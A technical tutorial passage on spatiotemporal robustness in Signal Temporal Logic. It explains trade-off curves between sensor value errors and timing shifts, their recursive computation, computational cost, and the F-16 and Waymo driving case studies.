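### Two waves that tolerate 12 steps or 3

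Lindemann and colleagues illustrate the difference between common and separate shifts with two sinusoids:

x₁(t) = sin(0.04πt)  and  x₂(t) = −1.05 sin(0.06πt)

The two values must differ by at most 1 at every step from 145 to 155. Both waves rise through zero at step 150, so they stay close together throughout this interval. The requirement still holds if both waves shift together by up to 12 steps in either direction. With a shift of 13 steps, they differ by about 1.03 at one end of the interval.

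With separate shifts, the signal tolerates only 3 steps. If the first wave is 4 steps late and the second is 3 steps early, then at step 150 the first is at −0.48 and the second is at 0.56, a difference of 1.04. A common shift moves both waves together, so only separate shifts can change their alignment. The separate-shift margin cannot exceed the common-shift margin, because separate shifts include the case where every component moves by the same amount.

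### The cost of checking separate shifts

When all components of a signal shift together by up to r steps, measuring tolerance to the shift requires at most 2r + 1 copies of the signal: the original, r early copies and r late ones. If the n components shift separately, the number of copies can reach (2r + 1)ⁿ.

| Components shifted separately | Copies for r = 20 |
|---|---|
| 1, or any number shifted together | 41 |
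| 2 | 1,681 |
| 3 | 68,921 |
| 6 | about 4.75 billion |

Testing a common shift does not require shifted copies of the signal, because evaluating an STL formula on a signal that is k steps late is the same as evaluating it on the original signal k steps earlier. The 2022 paper by Rodionova and colleagues uses this fact by evaluating the formula at each possible starting step and counting how many steps the unbroken run of "true" extends on either side of step 0. The drone's formula is true for all starting steps from −6 to 8, which gives the tolerances of 6 steps late and 8 steps early.

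No such shortcut exists for separate shifts in general, but an assessor can often avoid the full count. A single violating combination is enough to show that the signal does not tolerate the limit, so the likely worst cases, such as one vehicle early and the other late, are worth checking first. Confirming that it does tolerate the limit requires ruling out a violation in every combination. If Δ_T is 3, that takes 7³ = 343 copies for three components, far fewer than a search up to 20 steps. Besides grouping components that share a delay, Lindemann and colleagues suggest downsampling the signal and splitting the requirement into parts that each involve only a few components. Keeping every fifth step reduces a limit of 20 steps to 4, and the number of copies from 68,921 to 729, but it can miss a violation that lasts only a step or two.

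### What the separate margins leave out

A signal with a large margin for one kind of error can have almost none for the other. Suppose a second drone crosses the centre of the landing pad at step 9, where it is 5 metres from the edge, and is away from the pad at every other step. Its spatial robustness is 5 metres, compared with 3 for the first drone. But it can be delayed by only one step without missing the deadline at step 10, compared with 6 steps for the first drone. Which drone ranks higher therefore depends on whether value errors or timing errors are measured. Lindemann and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between two crossing orders at a simulated T-intersection.

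A fixed limit on value errors cannot represent a fixed delay for all signals, because the value error that a delay causes depends on how fast the signal changes. If both cars travel at v metres per step and the gap is still 12 metres, shifting each car separately by Δ_T steps leaves a gap of 12 − 2vΔ_T metres in the worst case. The cars tolerate 6 steps at 1 metre per step, 3 steps at 2 metres per step, and none at 7 metres per step, although the spatial robustness is 6 metres in every case. Schön and Lindemann give this dependence on the signal as their reason for not treating time as another spatial dimension.

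The spatial margin of an "always" formula also depends only on the worst step. A drone that comes as close as 4 metres to a no-fly zone once has the same margin as a drone that flies 4 metres from it for an hour. Both tolerate any error below 4 metres, but if larger errors occasionally occur at random, the second drone is far more likely to violate the requirement.

*Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) defines a time margin for records of timestamped events that lets each event shift by a different amount, whereas the margins above do not allow the delay to change from step to step. In the paper's example, a response must follow a request by 10 to 20 time units. Responses after 11, 17 and 15 units have margins of 1, 3 and 5, the distances to the nearer end of the permitted interval. The verdict cannot change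 as long as all the timestamp errors add up to less than the margin. With a margin of 5, a request logged 2 units late and a response logged 2 units early cause no violation. The definition suits message logs better than sampled positions because it does not cover numerical sensor values.

All these margins describe a fixed trajectory, so the cars' unlimited tolerance to a common time shift does not mean a controller could safely drive using position data that is an hour old.

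The assessor also cannot assume that the system tolerates both margins at once. The cars tolerate 6 metres of error per position sensor when the timing is exact, and separate time shifts of up to 3 steps when the positions are exact. If both cars are shifted by 3 steps in the worst directions, the gap is already zero, and any further error that brings the positions closer together violates the requirement.

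## Measuring tolerance to both kinds of error at once

The two cars tolerate either 6 metres of error per position sensor or separate time shifts of 3 steps, but not both together. At step t, the rear car is at 2t metres and the front car is at 2t + 12. If the rear car's signal is 3 steps early and also 6 metres too far forward, it puts the car at 2t + 12. If the front car's signal is 3 steps late and also 6 metres too far back, it puts the car at 2t. Either kind of error alone can reduce the measured gap from 12 metres to 0, and both together can reduce it to −12.

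### Trading metres for steps

With both kinds of error, the gap in metres at any step is

12 + 2(δ_r − δ_f) + e_f − e_r

where δ_r and δ_f are the time shifts of the rear and front car, and e_r and e_f are their position errors. Suppose that each shift lies between −Δ_T and Δ_T, and each position error between −Δ_X and Δ_X. The gap is smallest when all four errors work against the cars, as in the case above, and it is then 12 − 4Δ_T − 2Δ_X. The requirement therefore holds for every allowed error exactly when

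12 − 4Δ_T − 2Δ_X ≥ 0

If the timing is exact, Δ_X can be as large as 6 metres. Each step of time shift lowers this limit by 2 metres, so it reaches zero at 3 steps. The best jointly tolerable pairs are (6, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 3), in metres and steps. Plotting these pairs gives the trade-off curve, which consists of separate points because time shifts come in whole steps.

The assessor checks whether the limits lie on or below the curve. Limits of 3 metres and 1 step are acceptable because the cars tolerate 4 metres at 1 step. Limits of 3 metres and 2 steps are unacceptable because the gap could fall to 12 − 8 − 6 = −2 metres. Both pairs are within the separate margins of 6 metres and 3 steps.

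The curve depends on how the errors are defined. If positions can be late but never early, the worst gap is 12 − 2Δ_T − 2Δ_X, and each step of delay reduces the value tolerance by only 1 metre, so the curve runs from (6, 0) to (0, 6). If both cars always shift together, time shifts don't reduce the value tolerance, and the curve is the single point (6, ∞). Under the Euclidean norm, the value tolerances at 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are about 8.5, 5.7, 2.8 and 0 metres.

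The separate margins are the largest value error and the largest time shift on the curve, but they don't determine the points in between. For example, two signals with a single component, x, both meet the requirement that x be at least 0 at step 0. The "plateau" signal is 6 from step −3 to step 3 and −1 at all other steps. The "spike" signal is 6 at step 0, 0 at the three steps on each side, and −1 at all other steps. Both have the same separate margins as the cars, 6 units of value and 3 steps.

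| Signal | Value error tolerated at 0 steps | at 1 step | at 2 steps | at 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two cars | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Spike | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plateau happens to tolerate both of its separate margins at once, but the spike tolerates no value error once it is shifted by even one step. Halving both margins and rounding down, which gives 3 units and 1 step, is therefore safe for the plateau and the cars but not for the spike. With a one-step shift, any smaller fixed fraction of the value margin would also fail for the spike.

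### The general definition

Schön and Lindemann define spatiotemporal robustness for any signal x and requirement φ in two stages. The first collects every pair of limits that the signal tolerates:

D = {(Δ_X, Δ_T) : every perturbed signal x̃ within these limits satisfies φ}

Here x̃ is the signal after its components are shifted in time and then changed in value. Each pair in D is a guarantee for all combinations of errors up to that size. So if D contains (4, 1), it also contains (3, 1), (4, 0) and every other pair whose first number is at most 4 and whose second is at most 1.

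The second stage keeps only the best pairs in D. One pair beats another if it is at least as large in both numbers and larger in at least one. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs cannot be ranked against each other. For example, (4, 1) beats (3, 1), but neither of (4, 1) and (2, 2) beats the other, because the first allows more metres and the second allows more steps. A pair in D is maximal if no other pair in D beats it. Spatiotemporal robustness is the set of all maximal pairs, known in multi-objective optimization as the Pareto front.

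The same curve can be described in another way that is often easier to work with. Because the time shift comes before the value error, we can fix Δ_T, take every shifted copy of the signal that it allows, and compute the spatial robustness of each copy. The smallest result is the largest value error that the signal tolerates at that Δ_T. This tolerance can only fall or stay the same as Δ_T grows, because a larger limit adds copies and removes none.

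The partial order on pairs extends to whole signals, which lets us compare the two drones that had to visit a landing pad by step 10. The first drone is over the pad from step 4 to step 8 and is safest at step 6, when it is 3 metres from the nearest edge. If its position signal is up to 4 steps late, it still reaches that point by the deadline. At 5 steps late, the best point it reaches in time is 2 metres from the edge, and at 6 steps late it is 1 metre. Early shifts do less harm, so the curve, in metres and steps, is (3, 4), (2, 5), (1, 6). The second drone is over the pad only at step 9, when it crosses the centre, 5 metres from the edge, so its curve is the single point (5, 1). The curves cross, so neither drone is more robust in general. If the required tolerance is 4 metres and 1 step, only the second drone passes, but if it is 2 metres and 5 steps, only the first does.

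The definition needs requirements that include their boundary, such as "gap ≥ 0". With "gap > 0", the cars would tolerate any error below 6 metres but not 6 metres itself. There would then be no largest tolerable error, and the set of maximal pairs would be empty even though the cars satisfy the requirement. Schön and Lindemann avoid this by defining predicates with ≥, but they write their F-16 requirements with >, so readers have to treat those as ≥.

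A signal that violates the requirement even without added errors doesn't tolerate the pair (0, 0), so D and the curve are both empty. A car that overlaps another by a centimetre therefore gets the same result as one that overlaps it by ten metres. The separate margins, which are negative for a violation, can still rank such runs.

### Combining both tolerances in a single number

Earlier work also looked for ways to combine value and time. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) describes one from Donzé and Maler's 2010 paper. It fixes a value margin c and measures how long after a given moment the formula keeps a margin of at least c. Repeating this for every c gives a function that is already close to a trade-off curve. Schön and Lindemann acknowledge that the 2010 paper hints at such a reading, but note that it leaves the idea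 unexplored.

The 2010 method also differs in substance, because it measures how long a margin lasts and does not shift the components of the signal. The gap between the two cars is 12 metres at every step, so the method gives unlimited time tolerance for any margin up to 12 metres. This is correct if both positions shift together, once we halve the 12 metres to get the error per sensor. It is badly wrong if the positions shift separately, because the true tolerance then runs out at 3 steps.

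Akazaki and Hasuo combine value and time into one number by averaging. Their example is an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Ordinary STL does not distinguish an airbag that operates after 1 millisecond from one that operates after 9.99. For each deadline from 0 to 10 milliseconds, their "averaged eventually" operator takes the best margin reached by then, counting negative margins as zero, and then averages the results. If the airbag's variable jumps from −1 to 1 when it operates, the fast airbag scores 0.9 and the slow one 0.001. A score above zero still guarantees that the airbag met the original deadline. They keep a separate score for negative margins because positive and negative values could otherwise cancel out in the average, which would break this guarantee.

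The score is an area, with value margin on one axis and time on the other. Akazaki and Hasuo describe it as corresponding very roughly to the area under Donzé and Maler's function. But different shapes can have the same area. Suppose x must reach at least 0 within 10 seconds. Signal A is negative until second 5, then stays at 8. Signal B is negative until second 2, then stays at 5. A scores 8 × 5/10 = 4, and B scores 5 × 8/10 = 4. Yet A tolerates value errors of 8 together with delays of 5 seconds, while B tolerates value errors of 5 together with delays of 8 seconds. If a signal must tolerate a value error of 6 together with a delay of 4 seconds, A passes and B fails, even though their scores are equal.

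Akazaki and Hasuo designed the score for falsification, the search for a run that violates the requirement, and not for that decision. A search program needs a single number to minimize. The score helped a great deal in a test on a model of an automatic transmission, where the program had to find throttle and brake inputs that put the car into fourth gear within 4 seconds. The program failed in all 20 attempts with the ordinary margin and succeeded in 17 of 20 with an averaged one.

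A different single number can be read directly as a tolerance. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* fixes a largest delay δ, computes the trajectory's value margin under every delay up to δ, and takes the smallest. Training then favours a controller for which this number is high on average. If the number is 4 metres and the margins are true distances, the trajectory tolerates any delay up to δ together with any value error below 4 metres. This gives one point on the trade-off curve for delays, which is all an assessor needs if δ is known and fixed. If the sensor supplier later doubles the delay, someone has to recompute the number.

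### Building the curve from the predicates

Computing the exact curve of a long formula means checking the whole formula under every combination of errors. Schön and Lindemann therefore extend the recursive rules for value margins to curves. They start with the exact curve for each predicate at each step, such as (6, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2), (0, 3) for "gap ≥ 0". They then work up the formula's tree, combining curves where the older rules combined numbers.

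For "and", the combined curve is the lower envelope, the smaller of the two value tolerances at each time-shift limit Δ_T. For "or", it is the upper envelope, the larger of the two. "Always" is a repeated "and", so it takes the lowest value over all the steps in its interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. "Until" combines lowest and highest values as it does for numbers. The rules for numbers thus apply separately at each Δ_T. If one part of the formula has no value tolerance at some Δ_T, not even zero, an "and" containing it has none there either, and an "or" uses only the other parts.

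Suppose a drone films the two cars and must stay above a minimum altitude. It has been hovering 3 metres above that altitude since long before the assessed period, and begins to land 6 steps after the period ends. Its altitude can be wrong by 3 metres and shifted in time by 5 steps, both at once, without breaking the requirement, so its curve is the single point (3, 5). A shift of 6 steps would bring the landing into the assessed period.

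| Time-shift limit | Cars keep their gap | Drone keeps its altitude | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m | 6 m |
| 1 step | 4 m | 3 m | 3 m | 4 m |
| 2 steps | 2 m | 3 m | 2 m | 3 m |
| 3 steps | 0 m | 3 m | 0 m | 3 m |
| 4 or 5 steps | none | 3 m | none | 3 m |
| 6 steps | none | none | none | none |

Each curve consists of the pairs that no other pair beats, which are (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 3) for "both", and (6, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 5) for "at least one". The table also shows that the drone's altitude limits the value tolerance of "both" when the timing is exact or shifted by one step, and that the cars limit it from two steps onwards.

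Schön and Lindemann write these rules in terms of sets. For "or", they pool the points of both curves and keep the maximal ones. For "and", they fill in the area below each curve, take the overlap of the two areas, and keep its maximal points. They fill in the areas because two curves may have no points in common. For example, none of the cars' four points matches the drone's single point (3, 5), so intersecting the curves alone would give nothing, even though the cars and the drone tolerate some of the same errors.

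### Why the result never overstates tolerance

The central theorem in Schön and Lindemann's paper is that every pair on the recursive curve lies on or below the true curve. For example, if the recursion returns (2, 1), then every signal within 2 units and 1 step of the original satisfies the requirement. The proof is by induction on the formula's structure. It shows that if the curves of the smaller formulas lie on or below their true curves, then so does the combined curve.

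For a single predicate there is nothing to prove, because the recursion starts from the exact curve.

Suppose a pair of limits lies on or below the curves for both φ and ψ. Then φ and ψ each hold under every error within those limits, so "φ and ψ" does too. Conversely, if "φ and ψ" holds under every error within a pair of limits, so does each part. The set of tolerated pairs for "φ and ψ" is therefore the overlap of the sets for φ and ψ, and this step is exact.

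For "φ or ψ", suppose a pair of limits lies on or below the curve of φ. Then φ holds under every error within the limits, and so "φ or ψ" holds as well. The same goes for ψ. Every pair that either part tolerates is thus a pair that the whole tolerates:

D(φ or ψ) ⊇ D(φ) ∪ D(ψ)

The symbol ⊇ means that the left side contains everything on the right and may contain more. An earlier version of the paper had an equals sign here, which is false in general, and the May 2026 version replaces it with the inclusion. The theorem still holds because its proof requires only that the signal tolerates every pair the recursion includes, even if the recursion leaves out other pairs that the signal tolerates.

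Over a finite interval, "always" is a long chain of "and" and "eventually" is a long chain of "or". "Until" combines both, so the same two arguments cover all three. They also imply that the recursion cannot return a curve for a signal that violates the requirement, because any such curve would guarantee that the requirement holds when the errors are zero, which is false for that signal.

### How much tolerance the recursion misses

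The inclusion can be strict when different errors make different parts of an "or" true, as with the robot standing where the ranges of two beacons meet. With curves, the same loss also affects timing. For example, suppose the formula "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0" is evaluated at step 0 on the signal x(t) = t. No error can make the formula false, so its true tolerance is unlimited in both value and time. But an arbitrarily small value error can make either part false, a delay of one step makes "x ≥ 0" false, and an early shift of one step makes "x ≤ 0" false. Each part therefore has the curve (0, 0), and so does their upper envelope.

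That requirement is unrealistic, but "eventually" has the same weakness and is commonly used to express deadlines. Suppose x is 3 at steps 4, 5 and 6 and 0 at all other steps, and the requirement is that x reach at least 1 at some step from 0 to 10. A value error of up to 2 leaves x at 1 or more at the three high steps. If the signal is 6 steps late, the first high step lands on step 10, and if it is 6 steps early, the last one lands on step 0. The signal tolerates a value error of 2 and a shift of 6 steps at once, so the true curve is the single point (2, 6).

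The recursion evaluates each step separately. At step 5, a shift of one step in either direction still brings in a value of 3, but a shift of two steps brings in a 0, so the curve is (2, 1). At step 4, a delay of one step brings in a 0, and at step 6 an early shift of one step does the same, so the curve for both is (2, 0). The other steps have no tolerance because x is already too low. The upper envelope is (2, 1), which has the right value tolerance but only one of the six steps of time tolerance.

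As with the step counts at each predicate, the recursion uses the same step for every shift, although another high step could take its place. A longer deadline widens the gap between the signal's actual tolerance and the value the recursion returns. If x is high only at steps 499, 500 and 501 and the deadline is step 1000, the signal tolerates shifts of up to 501 steps, but the recursion still returns 1.

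The recursion underestimates the first drone's time tolerance by four steps at every level. The true curve is (3, 4), (2, 5), (1, 6), but the recursion gives (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2). An assessor with limits of 2 metres and 3 steps would have to report that the recursion could not confirm the tolerance, even though the drone would land on time.

As with value margins, a formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always", such as the cars' requirement, gets its exact curve because those steps of the proof are equalities. An "or" is also exact if its two parts depend on different components of the signal and all components can reach their error limits at once. Suppose a pair of limits is too much for both the cars and the drone that films them. Then some error in the cars' positions closes the gap, some error in the drone's altitude takes it below the minimum, and both can happen together.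 The "at least one" column in the table is therefore exact.

If the recursion gives a small number for a formula with a deadline, the assessor can use the second description of the curve instead. This means shifting the whole signal, applying the ordinary value-margin rules to each shifted copy, and taking the smallest result. For the signal with three high steps, this gives the full (2, 6). This method takes more work when components shift separately, and it is valid only if each shift stays constant.

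### Delays that change from step to step

The definition of spatiotemporal robustness uses constant shifts, so the true curve can overstate how much jitter a signal tolerates. The signal with three high steps tolerates a constant shift of 6 steps, but jitter of up to 2 steps can hide all three. Suppose the readings for steps 4 and 5 both show the value from step 3, one and two steps late, and the reading for step 6 shows the value from step 7, one step early. All three readings are 0, so x never seems to rise and the requirement fails.

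The recursive curve, by contrast, remains safe under jitter. Schön and Lindemann do not claim this, and their theorem covers only constant shifts, but it follows from their rules. Under jitter, each constant shift δᵢ in the error formula becomes a shift δᵢ(t) that may differ at every step but stays between −Δ_T and Δ_T. A predicate at step t depends only on the reading at that step, so shifts at other steps do not affect it. The predicate's curve already covers every constant shift within the limits, including the one at step t.

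The rest of the proof is unchanged because it does not require the shift to be the same at every step. If both parts of an "and" hold for every jittered signal within the limits, so does the whole, and an "or" holds for all of them if one of its parts does. For the signal with three high steps, jitter of one step is harmless because the reading at step 5 must come from step 4, 5 or 6, and x is high at all of them.

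Part of the tolerance that seemed wasted is therefore given up to cover a larger class of errors. When the requirement is that a single predicate eventually hold, the recursion gives the exact tolerance to jitter. If a pair of limits is too large for every step individually, then each step has some error that makes its reading fail, and with jitter all these errors can occur in the same run. So (2, 1) is the three-step signal's exact tolerance to jitter, while (2, 6) is its exact tolerance to constant shifts. The recursion still understates the tolerance of "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0", which neither constant shifts nor jitter can violate.

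The argument extends to lost samples and drifting clocks. If software repeats the last reading in place of a lost one, and readings are otherwise punctual, a recursive tolerance of 3 steps covers up to three losses in a row. The same tolerance covers a clock that is 0.1% fast for runs of up to 3,000 steps. The total shift at any step must stay within Δ_T, so if the clock is already 2 steps off and the two errors add up, the tolerance covers only one lost sample.

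The range of shifts need not be symmetric. On the vehicle that He and Shi measured, a reading could be from 3 to about 14 steps old, at ten steps per second. Suppose a controller's log must show that the vehicle entered a loading bay before some deadline. The reading at step t may come from any of the 12 steps from t − 14 to t − 3. The log is therefore certain to show the visit only if the vehicle stays in the bay for at least 12 steps in a row (1.2 seconds), starting at least 14 steps before the deadline. If the delay were constant, at any value in that range, a one-step visit would be enough.

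## Computing the trade-off curve for a trajectory

The recursion starts from the exact curve of every predicate at every step, and finding those curves is most of the work. By definition, the curve of "outside the no-fly zone" at one step of the F-16's flight depends on every possible error signal over the whole recording. With three components and 1,848 steps, each error signal is a list of 5,544 numbers, which Schön and Lindemann reduce to three.

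### From an error signal to an error at one instant

Because a predicate at step t depends only on the signal's values at that step, one list of errors e = (e₁, …, eₙ), with one number per component, can stand in for the whole error signal. The worst case for the predicate function h is then

g(Δ_X, Δ_T) = the smallest value of h(x₁(t − δ₁) + e₁, …, xₙ(t − δₙ) + eₙ)

over all errors with ‖e‖ ≤ Δ_X and all whole-number shifts δᵢ from −Δ_T to Δ_T. The predicate tolerates the pair (Δ_X, Δ_T) exactly when g is at least zero. The reduction loses nothing, because the limit Δ_X applies to each step separately. A full-sized error at step t is possible whatever the errors are elsewhere.

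### Raising the shift limit one step at a time

There are still two quantities to maximise. Schön and Lindemann use the ε-constraint method, a standard technique that fixes one quantity and maximises the other. They fix the time shift, since it comes in whole steps. For one predicate at one step, the procedure is:

1. Start with Δ_T = 0, where the only combination is no shift at all.
2. List the combinations that are new at this level, meaning those in which at least one component shifts by exactly Δ_T steps and none by more.
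3. For each new combination, find the largest value error under which the predicate still holds.
4. Take the smallest of these results and the previous level's result. This is the value tolerance at Δ_T.
5. Stop if some combination makes the predicate false even without a value error. Otherwise, raise Δ_T by one and go back to item 2, up to a maximum chosen in advance.

For the two cars, whose true gap is always 12 metres, the procedure runs as follows.

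| Shift limit | New combinations | Smallest gap among them | Value tolerance per sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1 | 12 m | 6 m |
| 1 step | 8 | 8 m | 4 m |
| 2 steps | 16 | 4 m | 2 m |
| 3 steps | 24 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 steps | 32 | −4 m | none |

The first four levels take 49 checks. Going through all the combinations again at each level would take 84.

The comparison with the previous level matters when a large shift does less harm than a small one. Suppose a drone is 5 metres above its minimum altitude at step 20, 2 metres above at steps 19 and 21, and 4 metres above at steps 18 and 22. For step 20, the new combinations give 5, 2 and 4 metres at the first three levels. But a limit of two steps also allows a shift of one step, so the tolerance at two steps is 2 metres, not 4. The procedure therefore produces (5, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2). Since (2, 2) beats (2, 1), the curve up to two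 steps consists of (5, 0) and (2, 2).

The program needs to store "none" and "0 metres" as different values. At 3 steps the cars tolerate the time shift as long as their positions are exact (0 metres), while at 4 steps they don't tolerate it at all (none). If the program stored 0 in both cases, it could report a time tolerance that does not exist when it evaluates an "or" or an "eventually" higher up the formula.

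### Finding the tolerable value error

Item 3 of the procedure can take a lot of computation. For an arbitrary function h, the program has to find the largest error size at which even the worst error leaves h at zero or above, and finding the worst error is itself an optimization problem. This problem is generally nonconvex, so a search may miss the worst error. The program would then overestimate the tolerance, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

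The program doesn't have to search when a predicate measures distance, because an error cannot reduce a signed distance by more than the error's size. If the jet's shifted position is 400 feet outside the no-fly zone, the program can use 400 feet as the tolerance. Schön and Lindemann describe this bound as tight for convex zones. The zone's shape hardly matters for finding the tolerance, though, because an error slightly larger than 400 feet can put the jet inside any zone that isn't infinitely thin.

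The tolerance of a linear predicate a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ b also has a formula. Under the maximum norm, it is the left side minus b, divided by |a₁| + … + |aₙ|. For the cars' gap, with coefficients 1 and −1, the divisor is 2. Under the Euclidean norm, the divisor is √(a₁² + … + aₙ²), which is √2 for the gap.

### Passing the curves up the formula

After computing the predicates' curves, the program works up the formula's tree and computes each node's curves only at the steps its parent uses. In the F-16's climb requirement, the parent of "above 1800 feet" uses its curves at steps 1349 to 1649. The program can store these curves as a table with 301 rows, one for each step, and 51 columns, one for each shift limit from 0 to 50. The rules for combining curves then apply to each column separately.

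This takes little computation because the table has only 15,351 entries, no matter how many combinations of shifts went into each one. Schön and Lindemann combined the finished curves of the F-16's three requirements into one in 0.0001 seconds.

### Counting the work

If three components can each shift independently by up to 50 steps in either direction, there are 101³ = 1,030,301 combinations of shifts. Evaluating a distance predicate takes one distance per combination at every step, or about 1.9 billion distances over all 1,848 steps of the flight.

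| Allowed shifts of three components | Combinations per step |
|---|---|
| Each separately, up to 50 steps early or late | 1,030,301 |
| Each separately, up to 50 steps late, never early | 132,651 |
| Two together and one separately | 10,201 |
| All three together | 101 |
| Each separately, after keeping every fifth step | 9,261 |

Grouping two components that share a clock cuts the work by a factor of 101. Other savings require no assumption about the clocks. A predicate about altitude alone needs only 101 shifts, because it doesn't depend on the other two components. A predicate that is already false at some step needs only one check at that step, because the procedure stops at level 0.

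Parallel computing helps less. The checks within a level are independent, as are the steps of the recording, so the work is easy to divide between processors. But eight processors can make the computation at most eight times faster.

Many of the 1.9 billion distances are repeats. Suppose the three components take their values from steps 10, 12 and 15. The same three values appear at step 11 under shifts of 1, −1 and −4, and at step 12 under shifts of 2, 0 and −3. Yu, Yin and Lindemann (2023), in *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints*, count how many combinations remain without the repeats. With steps 0 to T, N separately shifted components and Θ possible shifts for each, the number is

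(T + 1)Θᴺ − T(Θ − 1)ᴺ

For the F-16, this leaves 56,996,248 distances, about one thirty-third of the original number. Yu and colleagues use the idea to plan robot movements that tolerate given time shifts. In their largest timing test, removing the repeats reduced the number of binary variables from 17,920 to 6,944 and the solving time from 84.0 to 6.7 seconds. Schön and Lindemann's algorithm starts over at every step, but a program could compute each distance once, store it and look it up later. At eight bytes each, the 57 million distances would take up less than half a gigabyte.

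### An F-16 flight and a robotaxi recording

Schön and Lindemann tested their method on the simulated F-16 flight and its three requirements, using MATLAB on an Apple M1 Pro laptop. The May 2026 version of the paper expresses the climb with "eventually" instead of the earlier "until" formula, which no flight could satisfy.

| Requirement | Steps covered | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the no-fly zone | 1500 to 1847 | 53.23 s |
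| Be clear of the threat corridor | 581 to 1847 | 2.91 s |
| Climb from below 1600 to above 1800 feet | 1349 to 1649 | 13.62 s |

The run times aren't proportional to the number of steps. The corridor requirement covers four times as many steps as the climb but took about a fifth of the time. An assessor with a different requirement will have to measure its run time rather than scale up from these figures.

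At each shift limit, the curve for the whole flight is the lowest of the three. The climb determines it below 30 steps, and the threat corridor determines it from 30 steps onwards. An ordinary value margin, which assumes exact timing, would have shown only the climb as the limiting part. If shifts of 40 steps are possible, changing the climb alone would not help, and the jet would have to leave the corridor earlier or by a wider margin.

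The other study uses a recording from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, in which a vehicle passes a crossroads moments before a pedestrian steps into the street. The two must stay at least 1 metre apart at every step from 0 to 90. When both paths can shift, the curve is almost a straight line, so each extra step of time shift reduces the value tolerance by about the same amount. This curve took 0.67 seconds to compute. With the pedestrian fixed at a point on the sidewalk, the curve is no longer straight and took 0.03 seconds to compute.

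Schön and Lindemann don't expect straight lines in general. They also found that the line's slope was not proportional to the relative velocity of vehicle and pedestrian. The two-car example shows how this can happen. The cars' relative velocity is zero, yet each step of time shift reduces the tolerance by 2 metres, because separate shifts move each car along its own path at its own speed.

A shifted path is harder to interpret when agents react to each other. Yu and colleagues restrict their method to agents whose movements don't depend on one another, since otherwise a shifted path can't be read as one agent running late. The pedestrian at the crossroads may well have been waiting for the vehicle to pass, and might have waited a second longer if it had come a second later. The curve still describes how large errors in the recorded positions and times could get before the recording showed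 a violation, but it is weaker evidence about how close the pedestrian and vehicle came to an accident.

Both studies add errors to a finished trajectory, not to the inputs of a learned controller, which might have steered differently if its readings had been late or wrong.

### Comparing an error budget with the curve

An error budget is the pair of limits that the sensors and clocks should meet. Suppose the position sensors of the two cars are accurate to 1.5 metres, and their readings can be up to 170 milliseconds early or late. At ten steps per second, 170 milliseconds rounds up to 2 steps. For a timing error of 2 steps, the curve gives a maximum position error of 2 metres, so the budget is within the limit by half a metre.

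A budget of 3 metres and 2 steps fails, although each limit is acceptable on its own. In a signal that shows the failure, the rear car is 2 steps early and 3 metres too far forward, at 2t + 7, and the front car is 2 steps late and 3 metres too far back, at 2t + 5. The rear car is then 2 metres ahead. Evaluating the original formula on such a signal is also a good check on the software.

This check also distinguishes a comparison that fails because a violating signal exists from one that fails because the computed curve is too low. The cars' curve is exact, so any budget above it has a violating signal. For a formula with a deadline, the recursive curve may be too low, so a budget above it is known to fail only once someone has found a violating signal.

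The curve also shows which repairs would be enough. If the shift stays at 2 steps, the sensors would have to be accurate to 2 metres instead of 3. Alternatively, better clocks could reduce the shift to 1 step, where the cars tolerate 4 metres of error. The engineers can pick whichever is cheaper.

A system with several operating modes should have a budget for each. Suppose the cars normally use a fast sensor with errors of up to 3 metres and 1 step, and switch in bad weather to a slower but more accurate one with errors of up to 1 metre and 2 steps. Both budgets pass, but a single budget combining the larger number of each kind would be 3 metres and 2 steps, which fails. Separate budgets are safe here even if the cars switch sensors during a run, provided both cars use the same mode at any one step, because the requirement applies to each step separately.

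An assessor who wants to check only one budget can stop the procedure at that budget's shift limit. The rest of the curve is useful when the budget is likely to change.

### Faults that change the result

A recording should extend past both ends of the range of steps that the formula uses, by the length of the largest shift. The F-16 recording runs from step −50 to step 1847. This covers late components, but for a component that is 50 steps early, the reading used at step 1847 comes from step 1897, which was not recorded. In the Waymo study, the signal and the requirement cover the same 91 steps, so any shift calls for readings from before the recording starts or after it ends.

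The states used to fill the gap affect the result. Yu and colleagues repeat the first state before the start, and after the end they continue the simulation with no control input, so a robot with momentum coasts at constant speed. They mention repeating the last state instead, but that would make a moving robot stop instantly. Recording for longer, or assessing only steps for which all the shifted readings exist, is safer.

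Checking only part of the required period can also overstate robustness. Schön and Lindemann computed the no-fly-zone curve only from step 1500 onwards, although the requirement covers the whole flight. Omitting steps from an "always" requirement can raise the curve but never lower it. For "eventually", the effect is reversed, so the omission cannot overstate robustness. A quick calculation can show whether omitting a step from an "always" requirement matters. If each of the jet's three coordinates changes by at most 10 feet per step, a shift of 50 steps moves each coordinate by at most 500 feet and the position by at most 500√3, or about 866 feet. A step at which the jet is 2,000 feet from the zone therefore tolerates at least 1,134 feet of value error at every shift limit up to 50. If the curve from the other steps never rises above that value over that range, omitting this step does not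 change the curve there.

Coarse sampling has a similar effect, because the worst moment may fall between two samples. If the assessor keeps every fifth step, each skipped reading is at most two steps from a kept one. For an "always" requirement, the result stays safe if the assessor rounds the shift limit up to a multiple of five and subtracts the most the signal can change in two steps. The two cars travel 4 metres in two steps, so this would take 4 metres off their 6-metre value tolerance. Downsampling suits signals that change slowly compared with their margins.

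Sign conventions differ between papers. Schön and Lindemann write a shifted component as x(t − δ), so a positive shift makes it late, while Yu and colleagues write x(k + κ), so a positive shift makes it early. This makes no difference when the limits are symmetric, but when they are asymmetric it can change whether a shift is judged acceptable. The drone that was over its landing pad from step 4 to step 8, with a deadline at step 10, can be up to 6 steps late or 8 steps early. With the sign reversed, a delay of 7 steps would seem acceptable, but the drone would miss its deadline.

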